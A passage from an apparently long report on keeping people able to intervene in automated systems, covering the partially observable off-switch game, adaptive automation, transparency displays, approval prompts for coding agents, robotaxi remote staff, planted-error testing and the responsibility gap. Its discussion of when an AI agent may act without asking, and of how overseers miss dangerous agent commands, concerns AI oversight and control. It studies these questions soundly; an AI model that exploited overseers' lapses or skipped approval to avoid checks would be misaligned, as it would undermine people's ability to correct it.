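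The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, remove this assumption. In their example, an assistant has obtained some code to delete a user's files. The code suits either the old or the new version of the user's operating system. Only the user knows which version the computer has, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

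| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer has the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, without saying which code it has, a user with the old version should refuse, because running the code would be worth −1 on average. A user with the new version should agree, for an average of +2. Always asking is therefore worth 1 overall. The assistant does better if it runs old-version code without asking, since the worst result is a harmless failure, and asks only about new-version code, which could crash the computer. That policy is worth 1.75, while never asking is worth 0.5.

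So asking less often can be better even when asking carries no penalty, because the user learns something from the assistant's decision to ask. It would be better still if the assistant could say which code it had, because the user would then run only code that suited the computer, and the value would rise to 2.

Garber and colleagues prove, however, that giving the person more information sometimes means the machine should ask less often. All of these results assume that the machine is pursuing the person's interests. If its goals might be wrong, the person also needs to check its judgement about when to ask, and the case for letting it skip the question is much weaker.

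### What the calculations leave out

The formulas treat the overseer's error rate as fixed, but the division of work can change it. Suppose that in the veto example the overseer errs at a rate of 0.2 in the first year, so the veto raises the value from 4 to 6.2. If the error rate then rises to 0.4 because the overseer gets little practice, the value falls to 3.4. The organisation would then do better without the veto, but a designer who ran the calculation only once would keep it. Evidence that skill fades this much is mixed, but attention can fade within a single session, so the detection rate should be measured in people who have already worked with the system for a while. It may also be worth paying for practice that would look wasteful in a one-off calculation.

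Designers also rarely know how often a rare error occurs. Sheridan and Nadler (2006), in *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*, report that people estimate proportions fairly well unless they are close to 0 or 1, and tend to treat one in 100,000 and one in 100 million as much the same. But such differences change the results of the formulas. In the example of 10,000 actions, a detection rate of 13.6% prevents $6,800 of harm if 10 actions are dangerous, but $680 if one is.

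Testing is of limited help because, after n actions without a failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Suppose a failure would do $1 million of harm, a check costs 50 cents and the person catches 13.6% of failures. Checking then pays if there are more than about 3.7 failures per million actions. A company would need more than 800,000 actions in a row without a failure to show that its rate is lower than this. Until then, it has to decide how cautious to be while the failure rate is uncertain.

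Expected value is also a poor guide to irreversible harm. A certain loss of $5 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $5 million have the same average, but the larger loss could bankrupt a small firm, leaving it no later gains to offset the loss. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value for choosing between person and machine. One common alternative in decision theory is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This protects against disaster, but taken literally it would forbid almost any useful action that carries a small risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that human intervention depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive each action is. This is a sensible middle course, but it does not specify how much extra weight an irreversible loss should get.

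The best division also depends on the goal. Inagaki describes computer simulations of a burst steam generator tube at a nuclear plant. The emergency procedure took the least time when the computer acted unless the operator vetoed it. The operator's workload was lowest when the computer acted first and reported afterwards. The simulations don't show whether saving a few seconds matters more than reducing the operator's workload.

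Some people want a human being to make certain decisions even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. We can estimate how much accuracy this preference would sacrifice, but we can't calculate whether the preference is right. In the fact-checking task, having people decide every case would make accuracy 1.6 points lower than the best division of work with GPT-4o, and 3.7 points lower than the best division with GPT-5.6 Sol. If V(x) stays the same, this loss will keep growing as the AI improves.

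## Can design keep people aware without giving up automation?

The value of an overseer depends on how many errors they catch, and designers can try to raise that number without changing the degree of automation. For example, they can make the display show what the machine is doing and let people undo actions. A design change relaxes the routine-failure trade-off if it helps people cope better with failures while keeping about the same routine benefit. If people cope better only because they do more of the work themselves, the designer has moved to another point on the trade-off, which may still be the right choice.

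### Automation that changes with the situation

The division of work between person and machine can change during the day. With adaptable automation, the person decides when the machine does more or less. With adaptive automation, the machine makes the change itself, for instance when the person's performance drops, when sensors suggest they are overloaded, or when an emergency begins. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reviews experiments on both.

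Letting people adjust the automation and letting the machine adjust it both have drawbacks. People who have to ask for help must do so when they are busiest, and some decide it isn't worth the trouble. A machine that switches unasked spares them this effort but may confuse anyone who did not expect the change. Heart rate and brain activity also rise and fall quickly, so a system that relies on them may switch back and forth unless its designers build in a delay. In an experiment by Kidwell and colleagues (2012), students supervised several autonomous vehicles. They performed better and felt more confident when they chose the degree of automation themselves than when the system adjusted it based on their performance, but their workload was higher.

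Many of the experiments compare adaptive automation only with manual work, so any gain may come from the automation rather than from its adapting. Sebok and colleagues (2003) controlled for this in an experiment with students doing a tracking task. One group got automated help when their brain activity indicated a rising workload. A second group got help on the same schedule, regardless of their own workload, and a third got it at random times. The first group tracked best and felt least burdened, which suggests that the timing of help matters as well as the amount.

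*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined 35 studies and estimated that adaptive automation improves performance by about 0.35 standard deviations and lowers workload by about 0.50. Safety measures, which include situation awareness and recovery from failures, improved by about 0.30. These estimates are rough, since all three confidence intervals extend exactly 0.25 either side. Some studies compared adaptive automation with manual work, so part of the gain may again come from automation itself. None of the studies measured whether people kept their skills long term.

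Adaptive automation relaxes the trade-off only if a period of manual work keeps people more aware after the machine takes the task back. Otherwise the system just alternates between awareness and automation. O'Hara and Higgins found only one experiment that directly tested whether adaptive automation helps people notice failures, reported in Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*. Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel for three half-hour sessions while automation monitored the engines. In the first 40 minutes, they noticed few of the automation's failures. One group then monitored the engines by hand for ten minutes, as did only the poor monitors in another group. Once the automation was back, both groups noticed more of its failures than before, an improvement that O'Hara and Higgins put at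 about 66%.

The ten minutes of manual control took up only a ninth of the experiment, and the benefit lasted into the automated periods that followed. This is some of the best evidence that design can ease the trade-off between automation and awareness. Handing the task back to everyone at a set time also helped, so a simple schedule may be enough. But the participants were not professionals, and the experiment covered only 40 minutes of monitoring after the manual period. Nobody knows how often a working pilot would need a manual period.

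The American company NuScale planned a similar measure for its nuclear plants, in which six operators would run up to twelve reactors from one control room and periodically do normally automated tasks by hand. General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor has a riskier arrangement. Its operators can choose manual, semi-automatic or automatic control, but the system reverts to manual when it detects an abnormal condition, such as an emergency shutdown of the reactor. This keeps the software out of situations it was not built for, but operators have to take over when something has gone wrong, which is the situation Bainbridge warned about.

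### Showing what the automation is doing

Engineers use "transparency" in two opposite senses, as Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) explain in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*. In the first, which human factors researchers recommend, operators can see into the automation and follow what it is doing. In the second, the automation works so smoothly that operators see through it and never notice it. Emails between the developers of the Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS software and the regulator show that the developers deliberately chose the second.

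Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested automation transparency with licensed crews in three experiments in a full-scale nuclear simulator. In the first two, displays showed the activity of automation that works on single components, such as controllers and interlocks (devices that block an action until it is safe). These displays appeared to improve the crews' performance. In the third, software carried out whole procedures and dedicated displays showed what it was doing, but the benefits did not appear.

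Automation for a single component may be easier to show. A symbol beside a valve can show that a controller has opened it. Software that carries out a procedure has a goal, a current step and conditions for moving on, and operators have to read these and relate them to the state of the plant. But the third experiment changed both the displays and the kind of automation, so a better display might have helped. Either way, Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in applying the principle to software that acts as an agent.

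Evidence from other fields is also uneven. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reports that awareness improved in several studies, while others had mixed results. Skraaning and colleagues found that tests of the best-known model of transparency, developed for military systems, gave inconsistent results for performance, trust and awareness.

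Transparency can make people more willing to accept advice without making them better at spotting errors. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 150 missions, with advice from software that was right 80% of the time. A detailed display showed how the software had scored each vehicle. If the scoring left out rain on a route, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the software's chart, so an attentive student could find the error. Across six of the group's experiments, the detailed display made people faster and better at accepting correct advice, but no better at rejecting wrong advice. It also made them more inclined to agree with the software.

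Tatasciore and colleagues also let students decide when to see the detail, hoping that people who asked for it would study it more closely. The students opened it on about 41% of missions, and no more often when a mistake would cost them more money. They also used the advice no more accurately.

The detailed display mostly gave people reasons to accept the advice, but to catch errors, they need to see what doesn't fit. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, recommend showing current data beside past and expected values. Marathon runners, for example, can have resting heart rates low enough to set off hospital alarms constantly. A nurse who sees a patient's usual rate can tell that the alarm limit is wrong for that patient. The recommendations draw on 120 articles and feedback from practitioners, but Jalaeian and colleagues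 did not test whether displays that follow them improve people's performance.

### Sharing the controls

With shared control, the person and the machine operate the same controls at the same time. For example, a car can gently turn the steering wheel towards the middle of the lane while the driver holds it. The driver feels which way the automation is steering and can overrule it by pushing harder, without having to wait for a warning or put their hands back on the wheel.

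O'Hara and Higgins describe a simulator experiment by Itoh and Inagaki (2014) that compared three ways to stop drivers from changing lanes into another car. One system gave a warning, one made the wheel stiffer, and one took over the steering. The takeover system worked best, and the stiffer wheel did about as well as the warning. Drivers found all three acceptable but rated the takeover lowest. People seem more willing to accept a machine that does something they failed to do than one that stops them from doing what they want.

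Shared control does not remove the trade-off. Petermeijer and colleagues (2015) found that after steering guidance stopped, drivers kept to their lane less well if the guidance had been continuous than if it had left them to steer alone part of the time. People can apparently come to depend on help they feel through the steering wheel. Shared control also requires a device that the person and the automation can both move continuously, so it has no obvious equivalent for approving a payment or a diagnosis.

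### Making people think first

Designers can also deliberately slow people down by asking for a judgement before showing the machine's answer, imposing a delay, or requiring a reason for accepting or overriding the answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs like these with 199 people. Some had to decide before they saw an AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. All three groups together followed wrong suggestions less often than people who simply saw the suggestion with an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this error most, and those who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more than others.

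Asking people for their own judgement before showing them the system's answer guards against automation bias, but they may then stick to their own wrong answers, as did many doctors who made a diagnosis before seeing an AI's. This approach therefore works best when someone else settles disagreements between the person and the system.

Asking for an unaided judgement in every case also gives up much of the time that automation saves. If an unaided judgement takes two minutes and accepting a suggestion takes ten seconds, a hundred cases would take 200 minutes instead of about 17. Asking for an unaided judgement in one case out of ten would take 35 minutes and still give people some practice.

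Delays and required reasons are easier to get around. A delay gives people time to think but doesn't make them use it, and someone in a hurry can enter the same reason every time. Approval prompts are also a form of friction, and users of coding agents accept nearly all of them. A one-session experiment cannot show how long any kind of friction keeps working.

### Moving the decision

An overseer can make the decisions where their judgement adds most without approving every action. Users of coding agents do this when they review a plan. NuScale used the same idea for reactor startup. Its automation carries out one sequence of steps, and the operators check the result before starting the next. This keeps the routine work automated, but errors within a sequence may go unnoticed until it ends.

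Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026) argue in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone* that some steps should stay with people however capable machines become, because human judgement defines what it means to do them well. Their example is research that sorts passages of text into categories. An AI agent may suggest categories, but a researcher decides which to keep. A second agent cannot start sorting until people have discussed and validated the categories and recorded that they did so.

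The software enforces this order, so nobody has to remember to step in. But the lock guarantees only that someone signs off, and a tired researcher could do that as casually as a programmer approves a command. Lehle and Kaesmayr present the design as a concept and have not tested how it affects people's work.

Users also care about what must stay the same, which a plan leaves out. If someone postpones a briefing by a day, the calendar and the team announcement should change but a paid flight should not. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents TaskVM, a system that lists what should change, what must not, and what the applications currently show. Users can edit the first two lists while the agent works. Before marking the task as done, the system separately checks fresh screenshots, so users do not have to rely on the agent's own report. However, the same AI model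 does the work and the checking, so it may make the same mistakes in both.

In an automated test, TaskVM met every requirement on 21 of 36 tasks, compared with 18 for an ordinary agent, a difference that could be due to chance. It also took 2.2 times as long. Yang and colleagues then had 37 people supervise recorded agent runs, once through TaskVM and once through a chat window. With TaskVM, people trusted the agent more (5.5 against 4.4 on a scale of 1 to 7) and felt better able to correct it (5.6 against 4.6). But their interventions were no more successful. With each interface, 18 of 35 interventions achieved the right result by the end of the task.

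More trust without better interventions could make people complacent. But the equal totals may be weak evidence about the interfaces. Eighteen people succeeded only with TaskVM, eighteen only with the chat window, and nobody with both. Such a split would almost never happen by chance. Yang and colleagues attribute it to how individuals behaved, but the tasks people happened to get with each interface may have determined who succeeded.

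### Making actions reversible

If an action can be undone, a person can still intervene after it has happened. Yang and colleagues call an action reversible if undoing it leaves no trace, as with clearing a draft. They call sending an announcement "compensatable" because, if it was a mistake, a second message can only limit the damage. Deleting an archive or completing a payment is irreversible. TaskVM gives actions these labels and shows users what an undo would restore before they choose to undo.

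TaskVM succeeded in 4 of 6 trials that required restoring an earlier state, while two ordinary agents without an undo command failed in all 8 of theirs. In the user study, 11 of the 37 people used undo at least once with TaskVM, and 2 did with the chat window. Undo is also hard to build. TaskVM's only failure in a separate set of 18 difficult tests came from its undo function.

Approval prompts can stop being worthwhile when dangerous actions are cheap to undo. In the earlier example with 10 dangerous actions, checking cost $5,000 and prevented $6,800 of harm. If someone can undo each dangerous action for $200, with no other harm, the same checking still costs $5,000 but saves only $272.

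This depends on somebody noticing the mistake in time. Reversibility gives people the time and technical means to correct a mistake but does not make them more aware. They may also lose the chance to undo it once a backup expires or colleagues have built on the error. Designers can often give people longer by moving deleted files to a recycle bin or holding emails for a minute before sending them, though this uses storage and delays messages. Designers have fewer such options in driving and medicine, where nobody can undo a collision and a drug may already be in the patient's blood.

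### Sending only doubtful cases to a person

An automatic check can deal with clear cases and leave the rest to a person. The Swedish mammography trial assigned its second radiologist this way. Filtering reduces the person's work, and it should also make errors easier to catch, because they are less rare among the cases the person sees. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, and a check flags 9 of them along with 200 harmless ones. The person then sees one dangerous action in about 23, instead of one in 1,000. The experiments on rare targets suggest that the person would miss a smaller share of the dangerous actions they see.

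The tenth dangerous action never reaches the people reviewing flagged cases. The method depends on the check being uncertain when it is likely to be wrong, and it isn't always. Anthropic's check, for example, wrongly treated a user as having agreed to an action. People who see only flagged cases may also lose their sense of what is normal and so take longer to understand a strange case.

Adding a random sample of unflagged cases would help with the second problem but would do little about the first. In this example, a sample of 100 from the 9,791 unflagged actions would have about a 1% chance of including the dangerous one.

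### Which remedies relax the trade-off

Most remedies protect only one or two parts of the ability to intervene.

| Remedy | What it mainly protects | Main cost | Effect on the trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting automation to the person's workload | Awareness, by preventing overload | Surprise, or the effort of switching | Mostly moves between points |
| Returning a task for short spells | Awareness, perhaps skill | Some manual work | Relaxes it, in one experiment |
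| Showing what automation is doing | Awareness | More to read, more agreement with advice | Relaxes it for single components; no benefit found for procedures |
| Shared steering | Time, technical means | Worse steering when the help stops | Another point |
| Judging before seeing the machine's answer | Awareness, skill | Much of the time saved | Another point |
| Reviewing plans and reserving steps for people | Authority, awareness at those steps | Little protection between steps | Another point |
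| Editable view of an agent's verified state | Technical means | Slower work | Unproven |
| Reversible actions | Time, technical means | Storage and delay | Relaxes it if someone notices the error |
| Passing only doubtful cases to a person | Time and attention for those cases | Less familiarity with ordinary cases | Relaxes it if the check is accurate |

Short periods of manual control and displays for single components seem to relax the trade-off by making people better at noticing trouble, though the evidence comes from only a few experiments. Reversible actions relax it by reducing the harm from errors that people miss, and automatic checks do so by leaving fewer errors to find. Neither makes people better prepared if a check fails or an action turns out to be irreversible.

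The most promising design for AI agents probably combines several remedies. An agent could act freely where mistakes are easy to undo, with an automatic check running throughout, and ask a person before it sends, pays or permanently deletes anything. Users would then see few enough prompts to have a reasonable chance of reading them. Nobody has yet tested whether they would catch more dangerous actions than Anthropic's testers did, and that would also depend on how much time and training their employers gave them.

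## What must an organisation provide for people to be able to intervene?

Managers usually decide how many machines overseers watch, how often they practise and whether stopping a machine needlessly counts against them. Managers often make these choices years in advance and for reasons that have little to do with oversight.

Andersson (2010), in *A Conceptual Model for Analysis of Automation Usability Problems*, studied the software that starts and stops the turbine in Swedish nuclear plants. He watched operators in a training simulator, interviewed seven of them, and traced operators' loss of involvement to causes at four levels of the organisation. In one chain of causes, a plant earns most by running continuously, so ideally it shuts down and starts up fully only once a year. That takes about two shifts, and the plant has seven shift teams, so most operators miss it. If the two teams on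 duty were chosen at random each year, a given team would have a 36% chance of missing it three years in a row.

Simulator training could fill the gap, but it also happens only once a year, and emergencies take priority because they matter more for safety. Operators told Andersson they felt insecure when they had to take critical actions on the real plant. The software's display doesn't help much, because it shows the sequence of steps but little of what each step does to the equipment. Andersson attributes this weakness partly to the company, which needs enough expertise to tell its supplier what operators must be able to see.

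Each decision in the chain is reasonable on its own. But Andersson did not measure how much skill the operators had lost, and he notes that detailed written procedures make up for some of the loss.

### How many machines one person can look after

A manager can estimate an overseer's workload with a simple sum:

share of time busy = machines per person × requests per machine per hour × minutes per request / 60

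Driverless cars are a good example because their remote staff mostly respond to requests. In early 2026, Aurora (2026) and six other companies described this work in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. Waymo's *Advice, not control* says that in February about 70 people were on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per person.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often staff step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. If one worker covered 43 Waymo cars, and each car sent two requests an hour that took 20 seconds each to answer, the worker would be busy for 29 minutes of every hour. If something unusual raised the rate to six requests, the worker would have 86 minutes of work each hour, and cars would have to wait. Sharing requests among all the staff helps when one neighbourhood has trouble, but less when a whole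 city does. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent a burst of requests about dark traffic lights, and the company acknowledged that the backlog had added to congestion.

Staffing for an average hour is therefore not enough. Zoox, another robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are and puts fewer cars on the road if the staff are overloaded. This is a sensible rule for any organisation that can't call in more people quickly.

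Waymo's fleet had grown to about 4,000 vehicles by October 2026, and the company plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). At February's ratio of staff to vehicles, that fleet would need about 467 people on duty. To manage with 70, Waymo would have to cut the time spent on requests per vehicle by 85%. The company says requests per mile have fallen substantially and expects them to keep falling.

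Human Progress reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule. It treats Waymo's much higher ratio of vehicles to operators as proof that the company's cars drive themselves. The ratio is good evidence that nobody is steering the cars remotely, but it cannot show whether Waymo has enough remote staff, since an understaffed company would also have a high ratio.

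### What remote staff may do

The companies give their staff different powers and working hours:

| Company | What remote staff may do | Hours and breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Give advice, which the truck may reject | 12-hour shifts, three or four days in a row |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | Shifts of 7¾ hours, with 10 minutes off for every 75 worked |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the route or, as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph | 7½ hours of active work, two 15-minute breaks and lunch |
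| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths, which the car may reject | Typically 9-hour shifts; staff can log out when tired |

Waymo's staff do not watch the cars between requests, so they oversee only the cases that the software flags as doubtful. With 43 vehicles per person, they could give each vehicle only about 1.4 seconds of attention per minute.

Referring a doubtful case to a person can still lead to a mistake. In Austin, Texas, a Waymo car's software sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were out, according to School Bus Fleet's account of the federal investigation. All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office wondered whether the worker lacked an American driving licence or had seen outdated video.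 The lack of a licence is an unlikely explanation, because the Waymo staff who hold foreign licences work in the Philippines, not Michigan.

How requests reach staff may matter more. Waymo wrote in its letter that the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone answers. That protects passengers from delays, but people whose answers rarely make a difference may answer less carefully. One case is not enough to tell whether this happened in Austin.

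### Targets that discourage stopping

Waymo judges its remote staff on "correctness and handling time", and Motional, another of the seven companies, also measures how quickly staff resolve a request. Speed has some value, since a stopped car can block traffic. But software can time every answer, while supervisors usually check only a sample for correctness. Unless a company weights mistakes much more heavily than speed, staff will get better ratings by answering quickly than by taking another look.

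A target can also directly penalise staff for disagreeing with an algorithm. In 2023 the American health news site STAT reported that naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm to predict how long patients would need in rehabilitation and told staff to keep stays within 1% of the prediction, or less than five hours for a 20-day stay. Former employees said they risked discipline or dismissal if they missed the target. UnitedHealth replied that the tool was a guide and did not determine coverage. But even when staff are formally allowed to override an algorithm, a target like this gives them good reason not to.

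People with the authority to intervene therefore need protection from sanctions for using it. Aurora tells its remote staff that it will not retaliate against anyone who reports fatigue or a safety concern. Waymo immediately withdraws a worker's certification after a mistake, and the worker must retrain before handling live requests again. This keeps someone who has misunderstood a rule from repeating the error, but it could also teach people to hide their doubts. If a needless stop counts as a mistake, the rule discourages the caution that Waymo presumably wants.

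Mitchell and colleagues recommend dropping output targets that discourage scrutiny and not assigning oversight to anyone who benefits when the machine's work is approved. For example, a programmer rushing to finish a feature is a poor choice to approve a coding agent's riskiest commands.

### Responsible for what the machine controls

The naviHealth staff were responsible for their patients, but the target gave the algorithm much of the authority over how long patients stayed. Eric Johnson's report for NASA, *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, treats this kind of mismatch as measurable. In a cockpit, it arises when the automation has the authority to carry out a function but the pilot remains responsible for the outcome, so the pilot has to monitor the automation. Johnson's team at Georgia Tech simulated an airliner's descent and approach with four divisions of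 work between pilot and automation, from highly automated to mostly manual, and counted this extra monitoring separately.

The mismatch explains why delegation often saves less work than managers expect. Suppose a task takes 60 seconds by hand and checking the machine's version takes 20. If the person remains responsible for the task, automating it saves 40 seconds. A manager who plans to save 60 leaves no time for the check, so the person must skip it or fall behind.

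Managers create this fault and can correct it by giving people time to monitor the machine, returning the decision to them, or making whoever controls the machine's settings responsible. Who deserves blame after an accident is a separate moral question.

Some organisations may have little interest in correcting the mismatch. In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (automated decision-making), Goldenfein argues that rules requiring an overseer also give managers a way to balance efficiency, compliance and liability. An organisation that employs an overseer mainly to satisfy a rule has little reason to help that person get better at catching errors. But Goldenfein overstates the evidence in saying that studies consistently find human oversight does not improve performance, because the results depend on the task.

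### Practice

People need other opportunities to practise the skills that an automated job no longer uses. In 2013 the American aviation regulator asked airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when their workload was low. Three years later, the US transport department's inspector general found that the regulator was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots did so. The effect of such a policy is hard to judge if nobody records the hours of practice.

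Simulator sessions are easier to verify, though pilots may learn to handle only the situations they practise. In 2013, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 18 airline pilots on stalls, wind shear and engine failures. The pilots responded well when each event was presented as it had been in training, but less promptly and less appropriately when it came as a surprise. In a 2018 experiment by Annemarie Landman and colleagues, pilots who had practised with varied and unpredictable scenarios coped better with a later surprise than pilots whose training was predictable. The experiment had only 20 pilots, but it suggests that an airline could get more from the same simulator hours by varying the scenarios.

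Neither experiment shows that practice restores a skill worn away by years of automation, or how long the benefit lasts. Practice also has to target the skills that fade. For example, the pilots in Casner's other study needed practice navigating without a map display more than they needed extra landings.

Buying equipment that is easier to use can increase the need for training. In a comparison of two dialysis machines in Andersson's thesis, the older machine was harder to use, so nurses had to learn its functions by heart. They were judged better prepared for unexpected events than nurses with the newer, more automated machine, although the study did not test what either group knew.

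### Breaks and rotation

People also need breaks, because practice doesn't help someone who is worn out. Under European rules, airport staff who examine a steady flow of X-ray images should normally stop after 20 minutes and do something else for at least 10. May Mobility's remote staff work for 75 minutes between breaks. The longer period may be reasonable, because answering varied requests is less monotonous than examining one bag after another, but the companies' letters contain no evidence that their schedules prevent errors.

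Breaks help only if the organisation can spare the person taking them. When a Waymo worker logs out, the software immediately sends their requests to other workers, so nobody has to find a replacement before resting. May Mobility's managers also assess staff before each shift and remove anyone who is too tired to continue. Someone who supervises an AI agent alone while doing another job has nobody to take over. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating people between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, which would give them practice as well as a rest.

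### Planting errors to test overseers

An organisation can find out whether its overseers are paying attention by planting errors and counting how many they catch. Airports have done this for years with threat image projection, in which an X-ray machine occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. A message appears if the screener misses the threat, and one also appears if the screener spots it, explaining that it was artificial.

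A few test results give only a rough estimate of how well a person detects threats. Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger concluded in 2005 that airports should pool many results before judging an individual, and should use a large set of images that represents the real threats. A screener who catches 16 of 20 planted items scores 80%, but their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. With 160 out of 200, the range narrows to between 74% and 85%. A small organisation will usually learn more about its team than about any one person.

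Planted items also make threats less rare, which should help screeners find them but may cause more false alarms. Airports should therefore count needless bag searches as well as misses.

The same method could work for AI agents. Anthropic's experiment used a planted command, and an employer could do the same if the software prevented the command from running when someone approved it. Mitchell and colleagues propose that a missed error should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the results to rate their staff. People who fear the test may start refusing anything unusual, which would improve their score without improving their judgement.

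### Whether the savings survive

One objection to providing extra staff, practice and rest is that they use up the savings automation was meant to bring. Andersson assumes that process plants will never reduce automation without a strong economic or safety reason, so he concentrates on improving the displays.

The objection is weak for Waymo. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. At an assumed average of 20 mph, human drivers would need about 200,000 hours to cover the four million miles that Waymo's cars drove each week in February. Doubling the remote staff would therefore use only about 6% of the driving time saved. With one person for every three cars, as China once required, staff would work a third as many hours as the drivers.

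The objection is stronger where automation saves only seconds per case, as with approval prompts. In the earlier example, checking 10,000 actions cost $5,000, and 10 of the actions would each have done $5,000 of harm. A paid 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work would add about $670. If breaks raised detection from the 5% of Anthropic's tired testers to the 17% of its fresh ones, they would prevent another $6,000 of harm. They would pay for themselves even if detection rose by only about a ninth as much. But fatigue may not explain the whole difference, and Anthropic did not test breaks.

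Evidence from real workplaces shows that human intervention is valuable, but not how valuable. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Utredning och kartläggning av tillfällen då människan räddat och förbättrat en situation* (2011) surveyed events at nuclear plants in which people rescued a situation that the automation could not handle. It suggests that operators' everyday corrections may also matter for safety. But a survey of rescues leaves out the occasions when people made things worse, so it cannot justify a particular budget for staff or training. An employer could get more useful figures by planting errors before and after a change in breaks or practice, then comparing the number of extra errors caught with the cost of the change.

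## Who is responsible when a person was supposed to intervene?

An employer who gives overseers too little time, practice or authority can still blame them when the machine goes wrong. That seems unfair, since people do not usually deserve blame for what they could not prevent. But the engineers who built the machine may not have foreseen the failure. Some philosophers conclude that delegating to machines that learn can lead to harm that nobody is responsible for.

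### The responsibility gap

The classic version of this argument is Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from how people assign blame for ordinary objects. If someone uses a candle normally and burns down the house, they are responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. For a complicated machine, the operating manual sets this boundary. It tells operators what the machine will do, which gives them control over it and therefore responsibility for it. Matthias argues that learning machines break this arrangement:

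1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
2. The operator of a learning machine neither decides nor can predict what it will do.
3. Its designers cannot predict this either, because the machine changes its behaviour as it learns from its surroundings.
4. When such a machine does harm while working as designed, therefore, nobody is responsible.

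Matthias imagines a lift system that learns a building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, who misses an important meeting as a result. Nobody programmed the delay, and it isn't a defect either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

Matthias argues against relying on a human overseer. His more convincing argument is that people cannot supervise a machine that has more information than they do or acts too fast for them. Bainbridge also made this point about process plants. Matthias goes too far when he argues that if every machine could have an expert to control it, nobody would need the machine, since checking an answer often takes much less time than producing one.

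Sparrow's *Killer robots* (2007) applies similar reasoning to war, imagining an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the buyers that it could attack the wrong targets, and Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander sent the aircraft but did not choose the target. Punishing the aircraft would make no sense. Sparrow believes that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons is wrong. Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines and must find a new way to deal with responsibility for them.

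Sparrow also doubts that requiring human approval would solve the problem for long. An enemy can jam the radio link to the operator, and a weapon that needs permission to fire may lose to one that doesn't. Even a pilot who makes the final decision to fire may depend on software that labels other aircraft as friend or foe.

### Replies to the argument

People can be responsible for something they could not control when it happened. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time but is still to blame for choosing to drink and drive. Similarly, a manager who puts one tired person in charge of fifty machines can be responsible for an accident that neither of them could have stopped at the time.

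Someone could also accept responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of sufficiently high standing could give a "blank check" for whatever autonomous weapons do. This would ensure that somebody answers for the harm, and a general who had to sign might think harder before using the weapon. But signing would not make the general guilty of a massacre they neither ordered nor foresaw. The signer must also be free to refuse, because a junior employee who signs because the job requires it takes on the blame without gaining any control.

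Whether delegation removes the operator's control depends on the design. For example, the user of a coding agent can restrict which files the agent can reach, read its plan and undo its changes. A user who did none of this had some control and failed to use it. To judge how much control an operator had, investigators can ask what the operator could see, how long they had to act, and what they were able and allowed to do.

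Designers seldom need to foresee the exact outcome to be responsible for it. An airline that skips maintenance is responsible for a resulting crash even though it did not know which flight would crash. Matthias dismisses statistical predictions because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly does not guarantee that a particular lift will. But a company that knows about the other 3% and sells the lifts anyway has chosen to expose its customers to that risk, and they can reasonably ask it to justify the choice.

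Sparrow considers a similar reply, that commanders are responsible for artillery shells that miss their targets. He answers that an autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, so the commander does not control what it does. But he also expects even very advanced machines to fall short of full moral agency, because it is hard to see how anyone could hold them responsible. If so, his comparison with children fails. Parents stop being responsible for their children because the children become able to take responsibility themselves, so a weapon that cannot do this does not excuse its commander on the same grounds.

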